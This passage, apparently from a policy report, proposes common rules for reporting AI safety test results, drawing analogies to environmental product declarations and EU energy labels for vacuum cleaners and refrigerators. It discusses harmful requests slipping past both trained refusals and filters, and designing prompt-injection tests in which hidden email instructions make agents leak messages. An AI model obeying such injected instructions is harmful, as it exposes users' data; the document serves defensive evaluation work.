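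The four results also show how much the safeguards' weaknesses overlap. Of the 100 requests that get past the refusals, 20 also get past the filter, perhaps because the same disguise works against both. If the safeguards failed independently, the filter would miss only a tenth of the 100, or 10. A developer that tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the failure rates would therefore report half the true figure. The separate tests alone show only that the true figure is between 0 and 100.

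Most practical questions can be answered just by subtracting one row from another. A bank deciding whether to keep paying for the filter needs to know that dropping it would let through 80 more requests if the trained refusals stay on. Someone who plans to run the model without trained refusals needs to know that the filter would stop 900 requests. The average of the two figures, 490, is not the answer to either question.

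The EU's Code of Practice partly covers this. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must give the AI Office a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model "fully elicited", or pushed to show everything it can do. These two cases roughly correspond to the last and first rows of the table. The comparison shows how much the risk depends on the safeguards as a group, but not what happens when one of them fails.

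With more layers, testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, since five safeguards have 32 combinations. A developer could instead test with every safeguard off, with every safeguard on, and with each one removed in turn, which takes seven tests for five safeguards. This would miss some interactions, such as when two safeguards overlap so much that removing either one alone changes nothing, but it covers the failures a buyer is most likely to face.

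### Developers and deployers

The filter and the model often come from different companies. If a developer trains the refusals and a software firm adds the filter before selling the agent to the bank, each can truthfully advertise that its part stops 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. But 820 of those requests are the same for both, so they are mostly claiming the same benefit, like the steel makers.

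A more dangerous error is for each company to rely on the other. Suppose the developer decides that its model is safe to release because only 20 requests pass with a filter, which it assumes customers will use. The software firm mistakes 20 for the model's rate without a filter and drops the filter to save money. Nobody has published a false number, but the bank's agent now lets 100 requests through.

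The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) deals mainly with the developer's side and covers models rather than finished systems. Developers must still explain to the AI Office what they assumed about how others would build the model into products, and they must tell the firms that build on their models how to report serious incidents. When a developer reports an incident, it must analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed. This should help people learn from accidents, but the code doesn't settle in advance who runs the filter.

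If a request passes two companies' safeguards, either company could have prevented the harm, so it makes sense to hold each fully responsible rather than divide responsibility into percentages. Many legal systems similarly let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. For each safeguard, a disclosure should name who runs it, who can switch it off and who tested it. The boundary statement could include this in an extra column.

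### Evidence from an earlier model

Developers also reuse evidence across their own models. A full risk assessment is expensive, so the EU code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little work left to do that is specific to those two.

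The new model must meet three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible errors or minor increases that don't matter.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

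This is a sensible rule for dangerous knowledge, because a model with less knowledge of virology will probably be less help to someone making a weapon. The rule is less convincing for safeguards, because a smaller model's safeguards might be easier to bypass, and quick tests of ability wouldn't reveal that. The last condition is supposed to cover such differences, but a developer that runs fewer tests will find fewer of them.

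The code limits how far developers can reuse evidence from one model for another. A reference model must have undergone the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. This should stop a developer from justifying each model by the one before it, which would let small increases in risk add up just as small updates can. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

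For a buyer, the main drawback of the exemption is that developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. They also don't need independent outside evaluators for the risks concerned. The bank could therefore find a detailed report on a company's largest model and nothing on the cheaper one it wants to use. Even when a report exists, the bank needs to know which results came from testing the new model and which from the reference model. Developers already have to justify the comparison to the AI Office, so publishing the reference model's name, the date of its tests and a list of the inherited results would take little extra work.

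### Choosing a baseline for uplift

A model's uplift depends on what people could do without it. Here are invented success rates for novices who attempt part of a dangerous laboratory task:

| Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 10% |
| Search engine and the best downloadable model | 25% |
| Search engine and the new model | 30% |

The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over a search engine but only 5 over a model anyone can already download. The smaller figure is more relevant to a release decision, since attackers would use the downloadable model if the developer held the new one back. A government that wants to know how much AI in general has raised the risk needs the comparison with a search engine. Developers should publish the success rate of every group, because "doubles the chance of success" could mean an increase from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

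Overlap causes a problem here as well. If three companies release equally capable models in the same week, and each model alone would have raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, no model adds anything to the other two. Each company can therefore truthfully report zero uplift over what is already available, although together they have tripled the success rate. Averaging over the possible orders of release would assign each company about 6.7 percentage points. This is a reasonable way to share the blame, but it doesn't describe the effect of any one company's decision.

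Under a rule of this kind in the EU code, a developer doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. There is little reason to spend heavily on protecting a model when thieves could download a better one for free. But each more capable downloadable model raises the baseline, and developers who compare their models with it don't have to account for how far it has risen.

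Good uplift studies are also expensive, so developers often rely on benchmarks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might do this. The company would presume that a model has reached a dangerous level in biology if it scores about as well on benchmarks as models whose developers had already taken extra precautions, such as Claude Opus 4, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This is a cautious rule for triggering safeguards, but it measures similarity to earlier models rather than uplift.

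### Why risks don't add up like emissions

Allocation in life-cycle assessment starts from a total equal to the sum of its parts. Readers can check that the shares of the plant's 100 kilograms add up to 100, no matter how analysts divide them. Geyer used this check to show that the figure of 1.4 kilograms was wrong.

Risks often fail this check. Two independent 10% chances of a disaster give a 19% chance of at least one, but if the two risks depend on the same event, the combined chance may be only 10%. Two models can also be more dangerous together than their separate results suggest. An attacker might use one model to find a flaw in a bank's software and another to write an email that persuades an employee to give the attacker access. If the attack needs both steps and each model is good at only one, separate tests could show almost no risk from either.

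Harmful requests also differ in severity. Of the 20 that pass both safeguards, 19 might produce insults and one a usable recipe for nerve gas. The EU code's list of the features of systemic risks reflects this, since it includes chain reactions and cases in which a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. A developer could weight requests by severity, but the weights would be value judgements, so it should publish the unweighted results as well.

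METR notes that the code requires developers to have a process for judging their overall risk but doesn't prescribe one. One option METR mentions is to cap the probability of an outcome, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If ten companies each applied that cap to their own models and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year could reach 65%. Keeping the combined chance to 10% would limit each company to about 1% if all got the same allowance, but a company with many more customers than the others would probably ask for a larger one.

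## Writing common test and reporting rules

A developer makes its results clear by stating its unit, boundary and method of sharing credit. But the bank can compare them with a rival's only if the rival made the same choices, and companies rarely do that without a written rule. Makers of building products have had such rules for years, yet their declarations are often still not comparable, mostly because too many organisations write the rules.

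### How product category rules are made

ASTM International, a standards body, lists separate product category rules for clay brick, asphalt roofing, and crushed stone and similar materials in its *Environmental Product Declarations*. Programme operators, the organisations that run declaration schemes, write many product category rules themselves. Europe has at least 18 such operators. According to Construction Canada's *The value of transparency documents for construction*, a manufacturer or trade association can also draft the rules, subject to review by an independent board.

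EN 15804, the European standard that defines the stage codes A1 to D, covers all construction products. Many operators publish their own interpretation of it, then add rules for a narrower group such as windows and doors. This is sensible, since nobody could write one detailed rule for both windows and concrete. But each operator decides separately what the standard leaves open, so two manufacturers of the same product can follow different rules and both comply.

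In *Comparison of type III environmental product declarations for construction products*, Gelowitz and McArthur (2017) checked 50 declarations for insulation, flooring and cladding against the 13 sets of rules used to write them. They found that 38% of the declarations lacked information that the ISO standard requires and 8% contained contradictions. Comparability ranged from 1% to 24% among declarations in the same product category, and from 8% to 83% among those written to the same rules.

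Researchers who cite this paper have also given a much lower figure for incomparable declarations under shared rules, 3% to 12%, compared with 73% to 87% under different rules. Both sets of figures imply that declarations written to different rules are seldom comparable, but they differ on how much shared rules help. The less favorable figures are probably safer because they come from the paper's own abstract.

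In an earlier thesis, *Evaluating the comparability of environmental product declarations*, Gelowitz (2016) found that flooring declarations were easier to compare than the others. Flooring companies had started publishing environmental claims early because floors affect people's health. Experience with publishing claims may therefore matter as well as the wording of the rules.

### One window, ten declarations

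To see how much the rule book matters, a group of researchers invented a Danish manufacturer and calculated the effects of a single triple-glazed window under the rules of four programme operators. They produced ten versions, five with ordinary electricity and five with certified renewable electricity. All ten used the same functional unit, one square metre of window for 25 years. These are the climate results with ordinary electricity:

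| Rules followed | Assumed life of the window | Climate impact compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| EPD Denmark, general European standard only | 25 years | – |
| EPD Denmark, plus European rules for windows | 30 years | 17% lower |
| IBU (Germany) | 50 years | 43% lower |
| EPD Norway | 25 years | Within 10% |
| EPD International (Sweden) | 25 years | Within 10% |

Most of the spread comes from the assumed life. If a manufacturer assumes that a window lasts 50 years instead of 25, then 25 years of service uses up only half of the window's life, so the manufacturer reports half the emissions from making and scrapping the same window. The total falls by less than half because people wash the window just as often.

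IBU's figure of 50 years is a default for manufacturers who can't determine how long their windows last. A company that tested its windows and documented a life of 30 years would report a higher impact than one that never checked, so the default gives manufacturers a reason not to test.

The Norwegian total is close to the one in the first row partly because two differences happened to largely cancel out. Production emissions were 12% lower, while maintenance emissions were 83% higher because the Norwegian rules specify three washes a year. Someone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the two rule books agreed.

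All four operators let a manufacturer buy certificates for renewable electricity and calculate its results as if the factory ran on that electricity. The researchers assumed wind power, and emissions fell in every case. The rules also differ for manufacturers that buy no certificates. EPD Denmark and EPD International require them to use the "residual mix", the electricity left after subtracting certified power. EPD Norway and IBU use the national average, which may include wind power that another company has already claimed.

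The study covers only one imaginary product in one country, no independent verifier checked the calculations, and the researchers chose the 25-year life themselves from Danish data on when people replace windows. But the 30-year and 50-year figures are both published defaults, and using 50 years instead of 30 still lowers the result by about 31%.

The researchers blame the number of rule-makers and the room their rules leave for interpretation. In Germany, for example, a manufacturer could choose among three operators, and nothing stops it from choosing the one whose rules make its product look best. They recommend a single set of rules for each product group, shared default values and one common database. They also suggest that operators review the declarations published under each rule once a year and clarify any wording that people interpreted differently. AI rule-makers could do the same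 with little effort, since the first ten model reports written under a rule would reveal many of the ambiguities that nobody foresaw.

### Reporting rules, tests and pass marks

People who call for "standards" in AI safety may want any of three things. A common reporting rule requires developers to disclose the same details about whatever tests they ran, a common test requires them to run the same test, and a common pass mark sets which results are acceptable. The European Union once had all three for vacuum cleaners: a standard information sheet, a laboratory test behind the energy label, and a limit on power.

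*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting rule. Its items fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test bears on, and what score would settle the matter.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there were, and how people or software marked the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how hard they tried to get good answers.
- Performance: the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
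- Baseline: how human experts did, or some other point of comparison.
- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to study the results before release.

STREAM doesn't assess the tests themselves. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though the paper says it would be easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to run the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft guidance is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)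 opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, and the comment period runs until February 22.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, released in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's first draft. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. They should always grade every model the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings to suit the test's purpose. They should also record the settings, including the model's reasoning effort, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards were on.

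The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of human uplift or how to interpret results. So neither it nor STREAM would help much with the bank's question about prompt injection. NIST's draft does cover agents, but like the other two, it doesn't require anyone to run a particular test.

Some common tests now exist. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as open to misuse. DualChem has no pass mark, and Scale's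 head of policy said that the government has to make policy decisions. A separate NIST programme, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, also uses questions that models haven't seen, but it will start with models that process images.

The White House kept more private. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the framework was still unpublished. There are good reasons to hide test questions, but there seems to be less reason to hide which risks the tests cover or how the results are scored. Scale published the size, subject and average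 scores of DualChem without revealing the questions.

Reporting rules should probably come first, because they take little effort and are useful even while people disagree about tests. Pass marks require agreement on how much risk is acceptable, which is much harder to reach, but they can work well once people agree. For example, the EU limited vacuum cleaners to 1,600 watts from 2014 and 900 watts from 2017. The European Commission's *Vacuum Cleaners* page estimates that average power fell from about 1,800 watts around 2010 to 700 watts in 2020 with no loss of cleaning performance, though the Commission is assessing its own rule. The limit is still in force, but the EU energy label for vacuum cleaners no longer exists.

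### Identical conditions or best effort

Suppose testers ask two models 200 questions about dangerous chemistry, first with one standard prompt and then after spending 40 hours improving the prompts and tools for each model. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Standard prompt | After 40 hours of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 58% |
| Model B | 40% | 66% |

B may know more chemistry than A but have trouble with the standard prompt, perhaps because it puts its answers in the wrong format. As the Network points out, a prompt that doesn't suit a model is a poor test of what the model can do. Anyone worried about a determined attacker needs the right-hand column, where B is more dangerous. The left-hand column is better for a claim about casual users, who will mostly type a question and accept the answer.

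A serious drawback of best effort is that the score depends partly on the tester. If A's developer used the full 40 hours and B's developer gave up after five, the published scores would be 58% for A and 45% for B, and readers would get the order wrong.

A rule can limit this problem by specifying the hours, computing budget and tools allowed for tuning. As with token limits, it could also require the score at several points, such as after 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours. Equal hours don't guarantee equal effort, because A's own engineers know its quirks and an outside team may not. It would be better for one outside team to tune both models, if it has about equal experience with each.

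Testers also have to avoid tuning on the questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network's guidance suggests using two to five questions for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result. On a 200-question test, that leaves 40 to 60 questions for the result. On the 33 private biology questions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, it would leave seven to ten, which is too few to be much use. A common rule could avoid this problem by supplying a separate set of questions for tuning and keeping all the others for the score.

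Grading is simpler, because there is no good reason to grade two models differently. Suppose models A and B each answer half the questions correctly, but A's grader also accepts a tenth of the wrong answers. A scores 55% and B 50%, although they are equally capable. Many tests use another AI model as the grader, so the rule should specify the exact version and require people to check a sample of its decisions. A grader with downloadable weights would also help, because if the grader is available only through a company's website, the company can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the test.

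Developers should report results from both a standard run and a tuned run. The standard run costs little and other laboratories can repeat it, while the tuned run is closer to what a serious attacker could achieve. For prompt injection, the standard run would use the same attacks on every agent, and the tuned run would give skilled attackers a fixed budget to tailor their attacks to each one. In both runs, the agent should have the settings customers get.

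### The empty dust container

A test that is easy to repeat may be unrealistic, and the EU's label for vacuum cleaners failed in court for this reason. From September 2014, every vacuum cleaner sold in the EU needed an energy label, based on tests with an empty dust container. Machines can lose suction as they clog with dust. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that the tests therefore misled buyers and favoured its competitors' bagged models.

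Dyson at first lost its case to annul the EU's regulation on energy labelling. The General Court of the European Union accepted that dust reduces a vacuum cleaner's performance, but found that Dyson hadn't shown that different laboratories would get the same results when they tested the same machine with dust in it (*Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling*, 2015).

After the EU's highest court sent the case back in 2017, the General Court annulled the energy label for vacuum cleaners in *Dyson v Commission* (2018). The law behind the label required information about energy consumption "during use", so the test had to be run with some dust in the container and produce scientifically valid results. The Commission argued that only tests with an empty container gave comparable results across laboratories. The judges didn't need to decide whether that was true, because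 a test with an empty container didn't meet the dust requirement. If no valid test with dust existed, they wrote, the Commission could have proposed a change to the law. They annulled the whole label because all the information on it depended on the test. According to the Swedish Energy Agency, the annulment took effect on January 18, 2019, with no transition period, and the regulation was treated as if it had never existed.

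Dyson then claimed €176 million in damages. The General Court of the European Union rejected the claim in 2021, finding that there had been "legitimate doubts" in 2013 about the accuracy of tests with dust (*Energy consumption of cyclonic bagless vacuum cleaners*, 2021). So the Commission had acted unlawfully by choosing to test with an empty container, but a careful authority could have made the same choice. *Dyson fails to bag a win in EU court battle over labels* (Ruffino, 2024) covers the company's final defeat.

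The technical problem was solvable, but more than seven years after the annulment took effect, vacuum cleaners still had no energy label. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) proposes tests with 100 grams of dust per litre of container and reports that trials across several laboratories had found the new methods acceptably repeatable. According to a trade association for commercial machines, the dust reduced the amount that cleaners picked up from carpet by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Another change, from five double strokes over the carpet to three, reduced it by 5.6 points, though the lawsuit wasn't about that change. These figures don't prove Dyson wrong, because they measure cleaning rather than energy use, and an average can hide a large gap between bagged and bagless machines.

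One lesson the dispute suggests for AI is that a claim should be no broader than the test behind it. The Commission had a legal duty to describe machines in use, but its test covered clean ones. A developer would be in the same position if it tested an agent on single emails and advertised it as safe for a day's work. An agent may behave differently after reading 300 emails than after reading one, so restarting it before each attack is rather like testing a machine with an empty container.

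The other lesson is that testers can make realistic conditions repeatable if they specify them precisely enough. Engineers did this for vacuum cleaners by agreeing how much dust to use. AI testers could agree on a recorded inbox of 300 emails and give the emails to every agent in the same order. Until the realistic test is ready, a rule could require the simple test for comparisons and ask for results from the realistic one as an experiment. If the Commission had done this for vacuum cleaners from 2014, it might have had a usable test with dust before it lost in court.

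### Outdated rules

A common rule can force everyone to keep using a bad measure. *Environmental Assessment Goes Astray* (Fiala, 2012), ANEC's position paper on life-cycle methods, gives the example of reusable bottles. If a rule assumes that every bottle makes 35 trips, study results will be more consistent, but the rule will penalise a company whose bottles make more than 40 trips and reward one whose bottles make fewer than 30. IBU's 50-year default for windows has the same flaw.

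The best remedy is to make the default pessimistic and let companies replace it with their own figure if they have evidence. If the default were 20 trips, a company whose bottles make more trips than that would have a reason to keep records. Similarly, the rules could require a developer that hasn't measured how well its filter works to report its results with the filter off.

AI tests also go out of date much faster than tests of bottles do. NIST's draft was still not final when the Network cited it in July, and developers had released several important models since January. It would help to separate the lasting parts of a rule from those that need frequent updates. The list of things to report could stay the same for years, while a public body replaced the attacks or questions used in the tests every few months.

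Each replacement interrupts the trend, but testers can measure the effect by running the old and new sets on the same few models. Similarly, according to the European Commission memorandum, the current batch of standard carpet for testing vacuum cleaners had nearly run out, and laboratories would have to check that the next batch gave similar results.

The 2013 vacuum cleaner regulation gave the Commission five years to review several points, including whether to test with some dust in the container. The court annulled the label at about the time that deadline passed. A promise to review a rule is therefore weak protection. A rule that expires after a year or two unless renewed would put more pressure on the people responsible.

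### Who writes the rules

Companies often help write the rules that affect them. Trade associations draft product category rules, the experts consulted on STREAM included people from leading AI companies, and NIST's draft reflects its centre's work with leading American AI organisations. A large developer could use this influence to favour tests that its own models do well on. It could also support requirements that smaller rivals can't afford, such as 40 hours of expert attacks on every new version.

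Companies should help write the rules because they know a lot about how tests go wrong. Dyson had a selfish reason to object to testing vacuum cleaners with an empty container, but it was right that the test didn't reflect normal use. A committee should therefore include companies with opposing interests, as well as buyers and independent testers, and a public body should make the final decision.

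Outsiders also need to see who requested which changes. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments on its draft, although disclosure laws might apply to them. This makes it hard to tell whether a later change came from a university, a bank or a company whose model had failed the test. NIST could publish the comments at almost no cost.

The cost to small developers is harder to avoid. One solution is to require the standard run from everyone, and the tailored attacks only from companies that are above a certain size or advertise their product as safer than a rival's.

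### Can rules remove subjective choices?

ANEC's broader objection was that more rules can't remove subjective choices. Fiala illustrates this with a dispute over hand drying. A 2006 study found that cotton roll towels were better for the environment than paper towels, assuming each person used one pull of cotton or two sheets of paper. The paper towel industry replied that people take 1.5 to 2 pulls of cotton, and disputed the weight of the paper and other assumptions. It then hired consultants, who concluded that correcting these points reversed the result.

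Some of these choices weren't really subjective. Someone could have counted pulls in a washroom, and a rule could have required this before either side published. Fiala has a stronger case with houses, which may last less than 40 years or more than 120. Nobody knows how long a house will last when it is built, so the paper recommends giving a range with best and worst cases, but notes that people would still have to agree on those cases.

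Fiala instead proposes simple indicators that people can measure directly, such as a refrigerator's electricity use, chosen through a political process. But this approach also requires common rules. A prompt-injection test is closer to measuring a refrigerator's electricity use than to predicting the life of a house, so Fiala's objections apply less strongly to it than to a full life-cycle assessment.

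Rule writers will still have to make some arbitrary choices, such as whether to allow 15 attempts or 50. The comparison can still be fair if both developers have to use the same number, but an arbitrary choice can also favour one type of product, as Dyson said testing vacuum cleaners with an empty container did. Before fixing a number, rule writers should try several values on several models. If the ranking changes between 15 attempts and 50, they should require both results.

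### A minimal rule for one risk

A first rule for prompt injection against email agents could be short. The numbers below are suggestions that someone would have to test first.

| Field | What the rule fixes | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often hidden instructions in emails make the agent leak messages | Product name and test date |
| Unit | Share of attack cases that succeed within 15 attempts, and leaks per 1,000 completed tasks | Results for more attempts, if available |
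| Product | The version on sale with its default tools, tested with filters on and off | Model version, host and settings |
| Inbox | The same 300 recorded emails in the same order | Any emails the agent couldn't read |
| Standard attacks | One private set for everyone, replaced every three months | Any earlier access to the attacks |
| Tailored attacks | 40 hours and a set computing budget, with attackers free to learn from failures | Who the attackers were, and results after 10, 20 and 40 hours |
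| Ordinary work | The same list of email tasks | Share of tasks completed |
| Grading | A definition of a leak, one named grader and a human check of 100 decisions | How often the people disagreed with the grader |
| Reference model | One downloadable model that every laboratory also tests | The laboratory's result for it |
| Results | Number of successes for each attack case | Any runs left out, and why |
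| Administration | Version of the rule and its expiry date | Who ran the test and who paid |

The reference model is the least familiar item and perhaps the most useful. It copies the trials in which several laboratories test the same vacuum cleaner. Suppose one laboratory reports that 8% of attacks succeed against agent A, and another reports 10% for agent B. If the first laboratory's attacks succeed 30% of the time against the reference model and the second's 45%, the second laboratory's attacks are probably stronger, and B may well be the safer agent. Dividing each agent's score by the same laboratory's reference score would be a risky correction, because the second laboratory's attacks might just happen to work well on the reference model. The bank should instead ask one of the laboratories to test both agents.

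## Reporting uncertainty and setting grades

Suppose the bank follows that advice, and a laboratory runs the same 200 attack cases on both agents. Agent A leaks messages in 6 cases and agent B in 12. Another 200 cases of the same kind might have produced nine leaks from each agent, so B may be no more dangerous than A, even though it leaked twice as often in this test.

### Chance differences

When a laboratory tries *n* cases on each agent and finds failure rates of *p* and *q*, the 95% interval for the gap between them is roughly

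(*q* − *p*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

If the laboratory repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true gap. For rates of 3% and 6%, the interval is 3 percentage points plus or minus 4. B could be anywhere from 7 points worse than A to 1 point better, so the test doesn't show which agent is better. If the true rates were 3% and 6%, the laboratory would need about 750 cases per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

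The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but both agents faced the same cases, so the laboratory can learn more from the cases where only one agent failed. Suppose B failed on the same six cases as A and on six others. If the agents were equally safe, all six of those other failures would belong to the same agent only about 3% of the time, so B is probably less safe. If the agents instead failed on entirely different cases, B alone failed on 12 and A alone on 6, and equally safe agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. The published failure rates are 3% and 6% in both scenarios, which is another reason to publish results for each case.

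An agent that leaks in none of the 200 cases may still have a leak rate above zero. With a true rate of 1.5%, it would get through 200 cases without a leak about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is 3/*n*.

### These questions or questions like them

The size of the interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

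Anthropic put 61 malicious requests to its coding agent ten times each, and the agent failed 9.7% of the time. The margins below are for the two most extreme ways those failures could be spread across the requests, and they show how much the spread can matter.

| How the failures are spread | Margin for these 61 requests | Margin for all similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Every request gets through about one time in ten | ±2.3 points | ±2.3 points |
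| Six requests nearly always get through, the rest never | Close to zero | ±7.4 points |

In the second row, repeating the requests adds almost no information. The developer has effectively tested 61 requests, not 610, and a different set of 61 might have included two such requests or a dozen. A margin of error calculated from 610 answers would be far too narrow for requests the developer hadn't tried.

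Many evaluators calculate uncertainty by dividing the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, which covers a wider set of questions, but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions. More attempts per question can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, can also narrow it but requires more assumptions. Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set, so a developer could truthfully report that its model scored higher on the benchmark even if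 a buyer had little reason to expect it to do better on other questions.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their scores varied more between questions.

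NIST mainly recommends that evaluators say which kind of accuracy they are measuring and disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. This is good advice for safety tests too, but generalized accuracy is only meaningful if the questions resemble a fair sample of the wider set. Chemistry questions may come close to this, but attacks fall much further short because attackers look for the cases that nobody tested. An interval also accounts only for chance, not for a lenient grader or testers who gave up after five hours, and these probably cause larger errors in many safety results.

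### Variation between runs

An AI agent can succeed at a task in the morning and fail at the same task in the afternoon. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic two sets of tasks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, and ran every task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's answers. (Some variation remains, partly because of rounding in the calculations and how busy the servers are.)

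If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that completes the same 60% of tasks in every run has a consistency of 1, while one that completes every task in three runs out of five has a consistency of 0.04, although both are 60% accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested. Their overall measure of reliability also includes how well agents cope with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well they predict their own failures. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in general assistance, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The customer service results come from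 only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. The researchers also used just one scaffold for each set of tasks.

They also left out deliberate attacks, in which consistency can help the attacker. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, points out that developers can fix an agent that always fails on the same tasks more easily than one that fails at random. That's true for ordinary work, but if an agent obeys the same hidden instruction every time, whoever discovers that instruction can reliably exploit the agent until the developer finds it too. The comment recommends reporting the variation across runs for each task, along with the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. With that information, the bank could tell an agent that fails consistently from one that fails at random.

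### How a refrigerator gets its letter

Most buyers won't read any of this, and a letter grade is an obvious way to summarise it for them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019) sets out how a refrigerator gets its grade. A laboratory measures the electricity the appliance uses per day at room temperatures of 16°C and 32°C, averages the two figures and multiplies by 365. It then divides the result by a reference figure for an appliance of that size and type. This ratio, expressed as a percentage, is the energy efficiency index, which determines the grade.

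| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest index allowed | 41 | 51 | 64 | 80 | 100 | 125 | No limit |

(As first published, the regulation had no class for an index between 41 and 42.)

Suppose a refrigerator has a reference figure of 250 kilowatt-hours a year and uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day in the cool room and 0.7 in the warm one. It uses about 201 a year, which gives it an index of 80.3 and a grade of E. A rival that uses 1 kilowatt-hour less a year gets a D, while one that uses 250 also gets an E. Because the grade can change over a difference of 1 kilowatt-hour and stay the same over a difference of 49, it is useful that the label also prints the yearly consumption.

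The reference figure is the label's functional unit, so a large refrigerator can get a better grade than a small one that uses less electricity. A large refrigerator with a reference figure of 400 that uses 240 kilowatt-hours gets a C, while the small refrigerator that uses 200 gets a D. The formula also makes allowances for features, such as 10% for a freezer compartment that defrosts itself. An AI grade would need similar allowances for agents that do more, and someone would have to decide how many extra leaks are acceptable in an agent that opens attachments.

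Each grade also has to cover a range wider than the measurement error. Suppose the grade limits for leaks were 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Agent A failed in 6 of 200 cases, a rate of 3% with an interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so its true grade could be any of three. If the evidence can't establish a single grade, the label should show the range of possible grades.

### Why the EU reset its scale

The original European scale also ran from A to G. Refrigerators improved until so many had an A that the grade no longer helped shoppers choose, so the EU added A+ and A++, then A+++. This avoided downgrading products already on sale. But from 2012, efficiency limits kept nearly all new refrigerators rated below A+ off the market, so A+ was about the lowest grade a shopper could buy, even though it sounded excellent.

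In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and screens. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) explains that a product previously rated A+++ might now get a B or a C. The law requires the Commission to set a new scale so that it expects no product to start in class A and most models to take at least ten years to reach it.

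That forecast has roughly held for refrigerators, dishwashers, televisions and lamps. It failed for washing machines: within six years, 90% of the models in the EU's product database, which counts models rather than sales, had reached class A. Electronic displays had the opposite problem, with a quarter of models still in G. Regulators are very unlikely to be able to set a ten-year scale for AI if they can't predict the efficiency of washing machines six years ahead.

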